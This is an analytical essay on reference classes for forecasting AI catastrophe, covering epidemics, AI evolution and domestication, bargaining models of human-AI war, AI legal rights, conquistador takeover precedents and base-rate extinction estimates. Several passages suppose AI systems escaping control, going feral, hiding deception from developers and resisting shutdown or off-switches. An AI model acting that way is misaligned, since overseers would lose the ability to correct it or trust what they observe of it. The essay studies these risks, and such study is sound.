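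The base rate looks much lower if each epidemic is a trial. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* counts 1,185 epidemic events worldwide from 1990 to 2019. Leaving aside HIV, which was already spreading, none reached the scale of COVID-19 except COVID-19 itself, so the rate is at most 1 in 1,185, or below 0.1% per epidemic. But at about 40 epidemics a year, that is roughly 3% a year, close to the other estimate. If AI escapes are frequent, a forecaster could accept that almost all of them will be minor and still expect a serious one before long.

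Epidemic death tolls can't be used to forecast deaths from AI, because copying a program onto more computers doesn't make anyone ill. An AI system would have to cause deaths in some other way, perhaps by disabling a power grid. AI incidents might still follow the epidemic pattern of many small events and a few enormous ones, since anything that multiplies can stay small for a long time and then grow very quickly. No pathogen has taken control of human institutions, so the epidemic record provides no direct base rate for loss of control.

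### Why do pathogens rarely destroy a host species?

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that parasites almost never kill off their host populations, and the record of recent extinctions supports this. Smith, Sax and Lafferty examined the 833 plant and animal extinctions since 1500 that conservationists had listed by the mid-2000s. Infectious disease contributed to fewer than 4% of them, usually alongside other causes such as habitat loss.

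An epidemic ends before it infects everyone mainly because susceptible hosts become scarce. Each infection leaves one fewer susceptible person, so R, the average number of people each case infects, falls as the epidemic proceeds. Once R is below 1, the epidemic shrinks. In the standard model of a well-mixed population, the share s that escapes infection satisfies s = e^(−R₀(1−s)), where R₀ is the value of R when everyone is susceptible. That share is 20% at R₀ = 2 and 0.7% at R₀ = 5. If 0.7% of humanity escaped infection, that would be more than 50 million people, not counting anyone who caught the disease and recovered.

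Pathogens can evolve to become milder. In 1950, Australia released the myxoma virus to get rid of rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because rabbits that lived longer had more time to pass the virus on. The rabbits also became more resistant, and Australia still has many of them. But not all pathogens become milder, and rabies has remained almost always fatal for thousands of years.

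The main exception is the chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. A 2019 assessment led by the ecologist Ben Scheele linked chytrid disease to declines in at least 501 species, 90 of which were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild. The fungus infects hundreds of species, and some, such as the American bullfrog, can carry it without getting very sick. It can therefore survive in these hosts as a vulnerable species becomes rare and go on to kill its last members, much as rats with other food can eat the last eggs on an island.

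As long as AI needs people to maintain its hardware, it resembles myxoma more than chytrid, because if people died, it would lose computers and its reproduction number would fall. The low extinction rate from disease is much weaker evidence about AI that could keep running without people.

### Would AI evolve like a pathogen or a farm animal?

These records matter more if AI systems come to evolve as pathogens do. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between companies and between militaries would be enough to cause this. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. AI systems vary, and developers copy the designs that do well and abandon those that do badly.

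If one business agent is told never to break the law and another is told not to get caught breaking it, the second has more options. It will generally make more money, so other companies will copy it. Hendrycks concluded that the most influential AI systems would probably be selfish, meaning they would pursue their own interests with little regard for people. This could happen quickly, because millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

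In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich replied that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, which produces meek and obedient animals. On this view, the deciding factor is who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and left offspring. They therefore count today's AI as domesticated, but not necessarily safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AI would be a grave danger if it went feral, meaning that it reproduced and competed without human supervision.

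In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar line but think AI is closer to crossing it. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and whatever copies itself best becomes common.

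Even a simple simulated ecosystem can produce cheats. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray filled a virtual computer called Tierra with copies of an 80-instruction program that did nothing but reproduce. Mutations produced parasites, programs of only 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbors' code instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites.

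Müller and colleagues think current methods are moving towards this. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to produce a modified version of one, and tests the result. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that the agents are still judged on two sets of programming problems that people chose, and that none of them reproduces outside the experiment. Boudry is right about this case, which counts as breeding under the definition both sides share.

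#### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

The two sides disagree more deeply about whether breeding is safe. Müller and colleagues point out that farmers selected animals for milk, meat or wool, traits that didn't affect how well farmers could control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control other species because they have more of it. Boudry answers that decades of improvement have taken chess programs far beyond any grandmaster without making them harder to control.

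Boudry is right that being able to escape control is different from having a reason to, but chess programs are a poor test of this because they represent nothing beyond the board, including their programmers, however well they play. Some researchers think almost any goal would give an AI a reason to escape control, since a system can't achieve much once someone has switched it off. Boudry and Friederich set that argument aside because it doesn't involve evolution, so their case for domestication is not a reply to it.

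Müller and colleagues also worry about who does the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users may select for engagement, offensive capability or getting past filters. Boudry compares this with medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs in different directions without a central plan. A system that people chose because it was harmful is still a bred one. This is a fair account of the cause, but it gives little reassurance about the outcome, and a forecaster estimating the chance of mass death has to include deliberate misuse anyway.

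In July 2026 PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticisms. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that developers can evaluate complex AI only by its behavior, as breeders do with animals, and so could miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry agreed that this was probably true and carried some risk, but said that breeders had always worked this way. Dog breeders knew nothing about genes, and potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants by accident.

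Unlike potatoes, an AI system might behave differently when someone is watching, and the comparison with breeders would then fail. Boudry and Friederich respond that a system hiding its selfishness must already be selfish. They say evolution could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

But developers can select only against behavior they notice. If they retrain a model each time they catch it deceiving them, any kind of deception they don't catch has an advantage, just as the protected copies did in the removal example. Boudry grants that blind evolution can produce deception without intent, though he thinks the deceptive behavior seen so far mostly reflects the human writing in language models' training data. Even if he is right, the behavior still makes test results less reliable.

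#### What would happen if AI went feral?

Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear at some point, by accident or on purpose, and would be very hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race rather than a disaster, with well-behaved AI systems helping to find and eliminate the feral ones. His closest precedent is the decades-long contest between malware and antivirus software, which has not had a truly catastrophic result.

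In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A security researcher largely halted it the same day by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. The copies couldn't adapt, because none could work out what had happened or differed in a way that let it keep spreading. The record of malware is therefore useful for forecasting how software spreads, but much less useful when that software can also learn.

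Boudry accepts the extinction of large animals after humans arrived as one exception to the rule that arms races don't end in permanent victory. He doubts that it applies to AI, because mammoths had no equivalent of friendly AI. That defence requires people to be able to tell which AI systems are friendly, so it depends on the same tests as before.

Domestication has a mixed record of keeping species under human control. Maize can barely reproduce without farmers, but cats, pigs, goats, horses and camels have established feral populations, and feral cats and pigs are among the world's most damaging invasive species. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that biologists often regard cats as incompletely domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Breeding can thus keep a species under control as long as it can't survive alone. AI is like maize while it can run only on hardware that its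 owners supervise, and becomes more like pigs as it gains the ability to find and pay for computers itself.

The two sides also disagree about how soon this might happen. Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled all of AI's evolution. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people already knew before 2020 how such diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, but acknowledged that evolution hadn't produced this ability.

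They would act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry rejected this precautionary principle as a general guide because avoiding a technology also causes harm. He cited deaths from air pollution where opposition to nuclear power kept fossil fuels in use. Both sides nevertheless support banning the release of self-replicating AI.

Humans and AI could also evolve together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* reports a proposal by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that people and AI could come to function as a single "evolutionary individual", like the two microbes whose fusion led to complex cells. One of those microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies our cells with energy. Mitochondria are extremely numerous but have lost most of their genes and can't live independently. For a partner in that position, such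 a merger would be closer to loss of control than to extinction.

### What could people measure?

A forecaster can't use the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem without some way to tell which one a given system is in. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- The system can start new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
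- Something introduces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Something selects among the variants, whether a benchmark, the market or success at evading removal.
- The system can act on its surroundings through a browser, cloud account or robot, for example.

A system with the first four has what Rana and Singh call an evolutionary loop, and the fifth determines how far the loop can reach. They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing which version came from which and what changed. They would also prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own. These checks would identify systems that could evolve, but wouldn't give the probability that one gets out of control.

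Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) are more quantitative in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, deriving three risk indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Models like these normally require counts over time. To estimate R for a self-copying system, for example, someone would need to know how many copies were running each day, how many new copies each one started and how many copies people removed. A company can count the copies on its own servers, but nobody has a complete count for a model that anyone can download.

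Competition is harder to measure. In the standard Lotka–Volterra model, named after two mathematicians of the 1920s, a population of size N that shares its resources with a competitor of size A grows at the rate

rN(1 − (N + αA)/K)

Here r is the growth rate when the population is small, K is the number its surroundings can support, and α is the effect of one competitor relative to that of one additional member. If α is 0.5, two competitors use as many resources as one additional member. The population stops growing at N = K − αA, so that size depends as much on α as on the number of competitors, A.

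Estimating α for people and AI would require data on how much electricity, land and water each additional AI system takes from human uses, and how much it adds to the resources available to people by making production more efficient. If it adds more than it takes, α is negative and AI raises the number of people the world can support. The sign could change over time. For example, a data centre may leave people better off while they own it and run it for their own purposes, but it would only use up their electricity if it later ran AI copies that nobody asked for.

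## What do conflicts between human groups predict for AI?

Human opponents, unlike viruses, can negotiate, and they settle most of their disputes without a war because fighting destroys lives and resources. If advanced AI systems had aims that conflicted with ours and could plan as well as people do, they might settle too. The history of wars, coups and conquests gives some idea of how often opponents fail to settle and what the winners then do to the losers.

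### Why a deal usually beats war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever go to war, given that both sides would be better off agreeing to the likely result without fighting.

Suppose sides A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as a territory. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. The war does damage worth a to A and b to B. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share above p − a to war, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any split between those two points to war.

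If A's chance of winning, p, is 0.8 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, then war is worth 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. Any deal that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both than war. That range is 0.2 wide, which is the sum of their losses from fighting.

A deal that both sides prefer to war can still be terrible for the weaker one. If an AI system had a 99% chance of winning a war, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 1% of the value in dispute, it would refuse any share below 98%. People would survive but get at most 2%, so in this reference class peace can also mean loss of control.

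Fearon's result needs fairly weak assumptions. A must have some true probability of winning, neither side can be risk-seeking, and the prize must be divisible. Even when a prize looks indivisible, such as a throne, one side can usually compensate the other with money or concessions on another issue. Another option is a lottery, which Fearon notes Mafia bosses have apparently used to share out construction contracts.

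Bargaining can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B thinks A's chance is 0.5. With the same losses from fighting as before, A wants at least 0.7 and B wants at least 0.4. Those shares add up to 1.1, so no deal satisfies both. Talking may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength, and a side that reveals its war plan to prove its strength may ruin the plan.

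### When one side is getting stronger

Even opponents who agree about their odds of winning may fight if one of them would have a reason to break a peace deal later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

Suppose humans and AI are dividing a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. Humans would win a war with probability 0.7 now but only 0.2 later, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The winner of a war now takes both prizes, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to humans.

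If humans keep the peace, the most they can get now is the whole first prize, worth 1. Later, the AI can set the terms, and it needs to offer humans only what they could expect from a war at that point, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to humans, so they attack because they expect more from war now.

Both sides would prefer a peace in which humans got 1.4 and the AI got 0.6, since war is worth only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI. But even if humans got all of the first prize, they would need 0.4 of the second, and by then the AI would have no reason to give them more than 0.1. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

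If humans' later chance of winning were above 0.4, peace could be worth more than 1.3 to them, and they would have no reason to attack. A rising power that wants to avoid war may therefore gain by limiting its own strength. Fearon sees the old European custom of compensating rivals for one's own territorial gains as an example of this.

Increasing the losses from war helps less than one might expect. If each side loses 0.2 by fighting, war now is worth 1.2 to humans. Peace is worth at most 1, because a loss that large lets the AI offer humans nothing later without provoking a war. Humans prefer peace only if the loss exceeds 0.4.

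An advantage from striking first can also rule out a stable deal. Suppose each side would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first, and each again loses 0.1 by fighting. Each side then needs a share of more than 0.55 to hold back, but the two shares would add up to more than the 1 available. Powell (2006) showed that first strikes, preventive wars and disputes over things that would make the winner stronger share the same basic mechanism.

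Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, because the European powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace. He thinks preventive motives are more common, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

### Would these problems be worse with AI?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that bargaining would be especially likely to fail between humans and AI systems of roughly equal power, partly because both sides would have poor information about who would win a war. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning, the two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and biological and chemical weapons might not damage a data centre.

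If both sides found a war equally hard to predict, that wouldn't by itself make them disagree about the odds. The uncertainty could even make peace more likely, because cautious parties dislike gambles. But Goldstein expects people and AI to analyse evidence differently. He also expects many people to be overconfident, because they assume AI will always be docile.

Power could also shift quickly. Goldstein points to steady gains from more data and computing power, abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, and AI that improves AI. The size of each shift affects whether humans attack. In the two-period example, if humans' chance of winning fell only from 0.7 to 0.6, peace would be worth up to 1.5 to them and they wouldn't attack. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon in which gradual shifts leave rational opponents more room to bargain. But a long series of small declines can still reduce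 humans' chance of winning to 0.2, leaving them with as little as a tenth of the prize after keeping the peace throughout.

Some disputes would be about power itself. For example, people might want an off-switch that an AI system didn't want them to have. Any concession on the switch would strengthen one side in the next negotiation, so a compromise would be hard to sustain.

Goldstein also thinks a war with AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies often respect borders or avoid poison gas because both sides have similar things to lose. AI might have no civilians, cities or territory, and its data centres might be inside human cities. He suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, to create a border both sides could respect. He also suggests measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth.

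AI might be better than people at making deals. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, points out that an AI system could let an opponent inspect a copy of it, or the two could jointly build a successor designed to carry out their treaty. States have never been able to do either. Clifton thinks deals could still fail, because early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could make themselves transparent, and pausing to become transparent might put them at a disadvantage. Two systems might also make incompatible commitments before either knew what the other had committed to. The argument is mainly about AI systems dealing with each other, and people would probably find an inspected copy harder to understand than another AI would.

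Because people build AI, they could prevent a shift in power by not training stronger systems, whereas Sparta had no such control over Athens. But this protects people only if enough developers hold back, and each may gain from training the next system even when all would be safer if nobody did.

Goldstein accepts that the bargaining model doesn't apply to AI vastly more powerful than people, because a conflict would harm such an AI about as little as treading on an anthill harms us. The model is most useful for the period when both sides could still hurt each other.

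### Could legal rights for AI keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law so that both sides gain more from peace. Under present law an AI system is its owner's property. An owner has reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals don't match the owner's, and a capable system would have reason to prevent that. They represent this as a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs:

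| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. So both attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, and it would change if, for example, attacking usually lost the attacker more than it gained.

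A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, because if one side destroyed the other there would be nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People and AI could then make many small trades, such as computing power in return for a cancer treatment. In an example with made-up numbers, trade adds 4,000 to each side's payoff when neither attacks. Peace is then worth 7,000 to each side, and attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5,000, so neither side gains by breaking the peace.

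Rights would also make it possible to punish an AI system, because a system with property and customers could lose them. Legal penalties wouldn't deter a system that already expects people to delete it.

Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but hope that granting AIs rights would signal that people intended to cooperate. A history of small, successful trades might build further trust.

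Fearon's example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, poses a problem for the proposal. Repeated dealings can't keep them honest, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. Trade removes the temptation only if each gunslinger would rather have the other alive as a partner. The proposal therefore depends on people remaining useful to AI.

Salib and Goldstein think people could stay useful even if AI did every job better. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. But they concede that this argument fails if AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy, or if an AI system is so powerful that nothing limits what it can do.

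Trade must also outweigh any shift in power. In the two-period example, the AI sets the later terms, so it could keep all the later gains from trade. Humans would therefore prefer peace to war only if they gained more than 0.2 from trade in the first period. Courts might stop the AI from demanding so much later, but only if they could still enforce their judgments against it.

An AI system could also use its income to become powerful enough to need no partners, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights the conflict would have come sooner, so at worst the rights delay it. This reply is good if war is the likely alternative, but much weaker if owners could have kept the system under control for decades. They also admit that delay could turn a war people might have won into one they couldn't win. They would attach duties to the rights, including limits on AI improving itself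 without oversight, and they oppose any right for AI to self-improve or reproduce freely.

### How often do conflicts lead to war, takeover or mass killing?

These models help explain why wars happen, but they don't give a base rate. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A forecaster can still count how often wars have happened.

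The Correlates of War project, which keeps the standard dataset on wars, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, or about one every two years. It counts only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Over roughly the same period, it lists more than 2,000 disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. Fewer than 5% of these disputes became wars. Many of the rest were minor, such as the seizure of a fishing boat, so the rate would be higher for disputes over a state's survival.

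The project also lists more than 300 wars within states. Goldstein notes that most wars today are civil wars, and thinks a war with AI could take this form if AI systems were part of human societies but had few rights in them.

Coups are the closest common example of a small group taking over something much larger from inside. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted 457 open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove its leader from 1950 to 2010. About half of them, 227, succeeded.

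A success rate of about half is worrying, but coup plotters usually act when they think they can win, and the count mostly leaves out plots that were abandoned or discovered early. An AI system that planned well would also choose its moment, so half may be a fair starting point for estimating the chance that an attempt succeeds once it has reached open action. The rate can't be used to estimate how often AI would make such an attempt. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for a week, which is far short of lasting control.

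The deaths of states are a closer analogy for losing control to AI. Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, and about a quarter of all the states (50) died violently. Almost no states have died violently since 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against conquest. An AI system might have no reason to respect that norm unless people could enforce it.

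Barbara Harff (2003) studied mass killing in 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder began during 35 of them, or 28%. These were already severe crises, so the rate for ordinary political conflicts is much lower.

A forecaster who chooses the rival-agent class can still start from a probability below 5% if each trial is a dispute, about 25% if it is a state's history over two centuries, or about 50% if it is an attempted coup. None of these trials ended in human extinction.

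### What happens to the losing side?

Defeated peoples have usually lived on under somebody else's rule. Fazal counts Korea, Poland and the Baltic states among her violent state deaths, but most of their people survived. Even when Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, it sold some 50,000 survivors into slavery. Conquered peoples have often been absorbed over generations, adopting the conqueror's language and marrying into its population. Nobody has a complete list of defeated peoples, though, and some small groups may have disappeared without a record.

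Conquerors generally had a reason to keep the defeated alive, because they wanted labour and taxes from them. Settlers who wanted only the land could be far more destructive. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when British settlers arrived in 1803. By 1847 violence, disease and removal had left fewer than 50 in the government's settlement, although other Aboriginal families survived elsewhere and have many descendants today. Similarly, an AI system would have a reason to keep people alive if it needed them to run its hardware, but could be far more destructive if it wanted only land and energy.

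Many defeated peoples recovered because someone else beat their conqueror. Korea escaped Japanese rule when the Allies defeated Japan in 1945, and a rebel army ended the Rwandan genocide in 1994. If AI defeated every human government, no outside human power would be left to intervene. The history of defeated peoples is therefore better evidence that people might survive a defeat than that they would later regain control.

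### The conquistadors

An AI system trying to take over would probably begin with a tiny share of the world's resources. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that this might not stop it, because small groups of Europeans conquered much larger opponents in the early sixteenth century with only moderately better technology.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520, but he returned and took it the next year.

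Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited its ruler to a meeting, captured him in an ambush and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, though some of his opponents there had more cannons.

#### Local allies

The number of Spaniards who landed in Mexico greatly understates the size of the army that defeated the Aztecs. According to Kokotajlo, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up about 1% of the force. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a city that had its own quarrel with the Aztecs. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled the whole region.

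In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than everybody at once. He imagines an AI takeover in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

A commenter on the talk added that the Spaniards mostly left native power structures in place at first, ruling through local elites and taking over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. This makes the conquest less surprising but no more reassuring, since AI could also find willing helpers and working institutions.

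These cases also show a weakness in treating humanity as a single player. The Tlaxcalans saw the Spanish as allies against an old enemy, the Aztecs, and did not see themselves as defending the Americas against Europe. A government or company might reason the same way if it were offered a powerful AI as an ally.

#### Disease

Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, after the Aztecs had expelled the Spaniards, and killed the new emperor along with much of the population. In Peru, an epidemic, probably also smallpox, killed the Inca ruler and his heir. Two of the ruler's other sons then fought a civil war over the succession, and Pizarro arrived as it was ending.

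After Matthew Barnett and others objected that he had underrated the role of disease, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew this caveat after reading three long history books. I think he was wrong to drop it for Mexico and Peru, where epidemics killed rulers and weakened armies that the Spaniards had yet to defeat. But disease can't be the whole explanation, because Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage before smallpox reached the capital, and Albuquerque had no help from epidemics in Asia.

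### Small expeditions that failed

Critics often accuse people of picking AI analogies to suit a conclusion, and Kokotajlo anticipated this charge. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted there would be similar cases from the same period, and then found Albuquerque. This was a reasonable test of whether other successes existed, but it can't show how many attempts failed.

When someone at the talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He thought some attempts to conquer parts of India had probably failed too. It isn't hard to find failures from the same few decades:

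| Expedition | Approximate force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque at Aden, 1513 | 1,000 Portuguese, plus Indian troops | Defenders repelled the assault |
| Ponce de León in Florida, 1521 | 200 | Calusa warriors drove the colonists out and fatally wounded him |
| Magellan at Mactan, Philippines, 1521 | 50 to 60 | Islanders killed him and his men retreated |
| Montejo in Yucatán, 1527–1528 | 400 | He withdrew, and a second attempt in the 1530s also failed |
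| Narváez in Florida, 1528 | 300 marched inland | Four survived |
| De Soto in North America, 1539–1543 | 600 | He and about half his men died without conquering anything |

Adding these six failures to Kokotajlo's three successes lowers the success rate from 100% to about 33%, so we can't use three famous victories to estimate how likely the next attempt is to succeed. The 33% isn't a proper base rate either, because a full search would find more failures and more successes, such as Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada's conquest of the Muisca of Colombia in 1537 with fewer than 200 men.

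Two of the failures involved men from Kokotajlo's own stories. Narváez was the commander Cortés had beaten in Mexico. Albuquerque was defeated at Aden in 1513, the year Kokotajlo says he completed his plan, and the defeat left the Red Sea open to rival traders.

Magellan's defeat also suggests how much allies mattered. According to Antonio Pigafetta, who was there, a friendly local ruler brought warriors to help, but Magellan told them to stay in their boats and watch.

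Kokotajlo answers the charge of selective evidence by saying that the Americas had no other empires as large as those of the Aztecs and Incas. This is fair, since Narváez found no emperor to capture in Florida and no tribute to redirect. But it also implies that the Spanish successes depended partly on how the conquered societies were organised. The Maya of Yucatán had no single ruler, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. Today's world has nearly 200 governments and no single ruler, although many of those governments depend on the same few cloud and software companies.

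## How much does the choice of class change the estimated risk?

The records of tools, organisms and rival groups come in different units, such as deaths per flight, extinctions per island and coups per attempt, so a forecaster can't compare them directly. Freitas-Groff converted several records into the same two quantities, the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources it comes to control. The average chance of extinction over fifty years ranged from about 1 in 19,000 in one class to 1 in 15 in another. His choices within a single class changed the estimate by about as much.

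### Six classes and two outcomes

Freitas-Groff's largest class, newly arrived species, covers humans, other primates and invasive mammals. Another covers past inventions that might have seemed capable of ending humanity. The other four are AI systems to date, product defects, threats that people have seriously proposed as causes of extinction, and governments and corporations. He took no extinction rate from governments and corporations.

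Neither of his outcomes is the same as loss of control, and he expects the risk of permanent disempowerment to fall between the two.

He weighted estimates equally by default, but gave less weight to those that largely repeated each other and sometimes changed the weights when a class seemed especially relevant. He gave the most weight to species, then to other extinction threats, and far less to the rest.

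He also had to put records of events that unfolded at very different speeds on one timescale. The loss of large mammals took tens of thousands of years, so a newcomer working at a human pace would have a close to zero chance of causing such losses within fifty years. AI might work much faster. Freitas-Groff used two clocks and weighted them equally. On the calendar clock, he multiplied the human record by zero. The other clock measured time in computations. He assumed that AI would do as much damage as people did once it had performed as many computations as all the human brains of the period, and he put the chance of reaching that point at about 25% within ten years and 100% within fifty.

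The 50% loss of large-mammal species therefore becomes 25% over fifty years and about 6% over ten. A forecaster who rejected the calendar clock would double both numbers. The computing clock is also questionable, because damage may depend less on thinking than on how quickly AI can build things or persuade people. Both clocks start when superhuman AI arrives, so the fifty-year results, which Freitas-Groff presents as estimates for 2070, would be too high for that date if such AI arrived in, say, 2040.

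Finally, he averaged the estimates in two ways, using the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) and the geometric mean of odds. The second converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds, takes the nth root for n estimates and converts the result back into a probability. A single estimate of zero would make the result zero, so he first replaced each zero with the smallest nonzero estimate.

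These are his fifty-year averages for extinction:

| Class | What he counted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly arrived species | Share of other species lost | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions per invention, with a prior | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | Recalls, withdrawals and deaths | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | Deaths in AI incidents, extrapolated | 0.07% | 0.14% |
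| Other extinction threats | Asteroids, biological weapons and others | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean of the estimated risk is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%, so the choice of mean alone changes the estimate more than a hundredfold. Given the weights assigned to the classes, most of the 3.75% must come from the species class.

### Why species and inventions change places

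Using species rather than inventions as the reference class raises the estimated risk of extinction if the arithmetic mean is used (6.7% against 3.9%), but makes it much lower if the geometric mean is used (0.5% against 2.8%). The study's detailed section on species gives somewhat different averages, 8.2% and 0.9%, but the ranking still depends on the choice of mean.

This is because the estimates for species are much more spread out. Three of them are 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%. Their arithmetic mean is 18.8%, nearly all of it due to the 50%. Their odds are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011, and the geometric mean of those odds (the cube root of their product) is 0.042, which is a probability of 4%. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates, but a very small estimate can affect a geometric mean as much as a large one.

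The estimates for inventions run only from 0.6% to 6.3%, so the two means are close together. This agreement shouldn't inspire much confidence, because all three estimates apply the formula for a record with no extinctions to the same default prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), and differ only in how many inventions count as threatening. If Freitas-Groff had used Beta(0.05, 0.95), every estimate would have been a tenth as large, and the two means would have been about 0.4% and 0.3%. Species would then have ranked above inventions on both means. He suggests treating the extinction figures for inventions as something like an upper bound, since they leave out everything else we know, including how long humanity has survived.

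### What dividing among apes and primates assumes

The species class has the widest spread among plausible estimates, and most of that spread comes from whether the human figures are averaged over other primates. Humans have caused many extinctions, but as far as Freitas-Groff could tell, no other primate species has caused any. He therefore calculated each human figure three ways: undivided, divided by the number of living great ape species, and divided by the number of living primate species.

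| Loss after humans arrived | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-mammal species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large-mammal genera | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| All mammal species, projected over a century | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The first column assumes that AI would be like humans, the one newcomer with general intelligence. The second treats the arrival of each of the eight great ape species as a trial. Seven led to no extinctions and humans count as 50%, so the average is 50% ÷ 8 = 6.25%. The third does the same for 450 primate species, which in effect assumes that AI is no more likely to resemble a human than to resemble any particular lemur. When counting genera instead of species, he divided by four for great apes and by 72 for primates.

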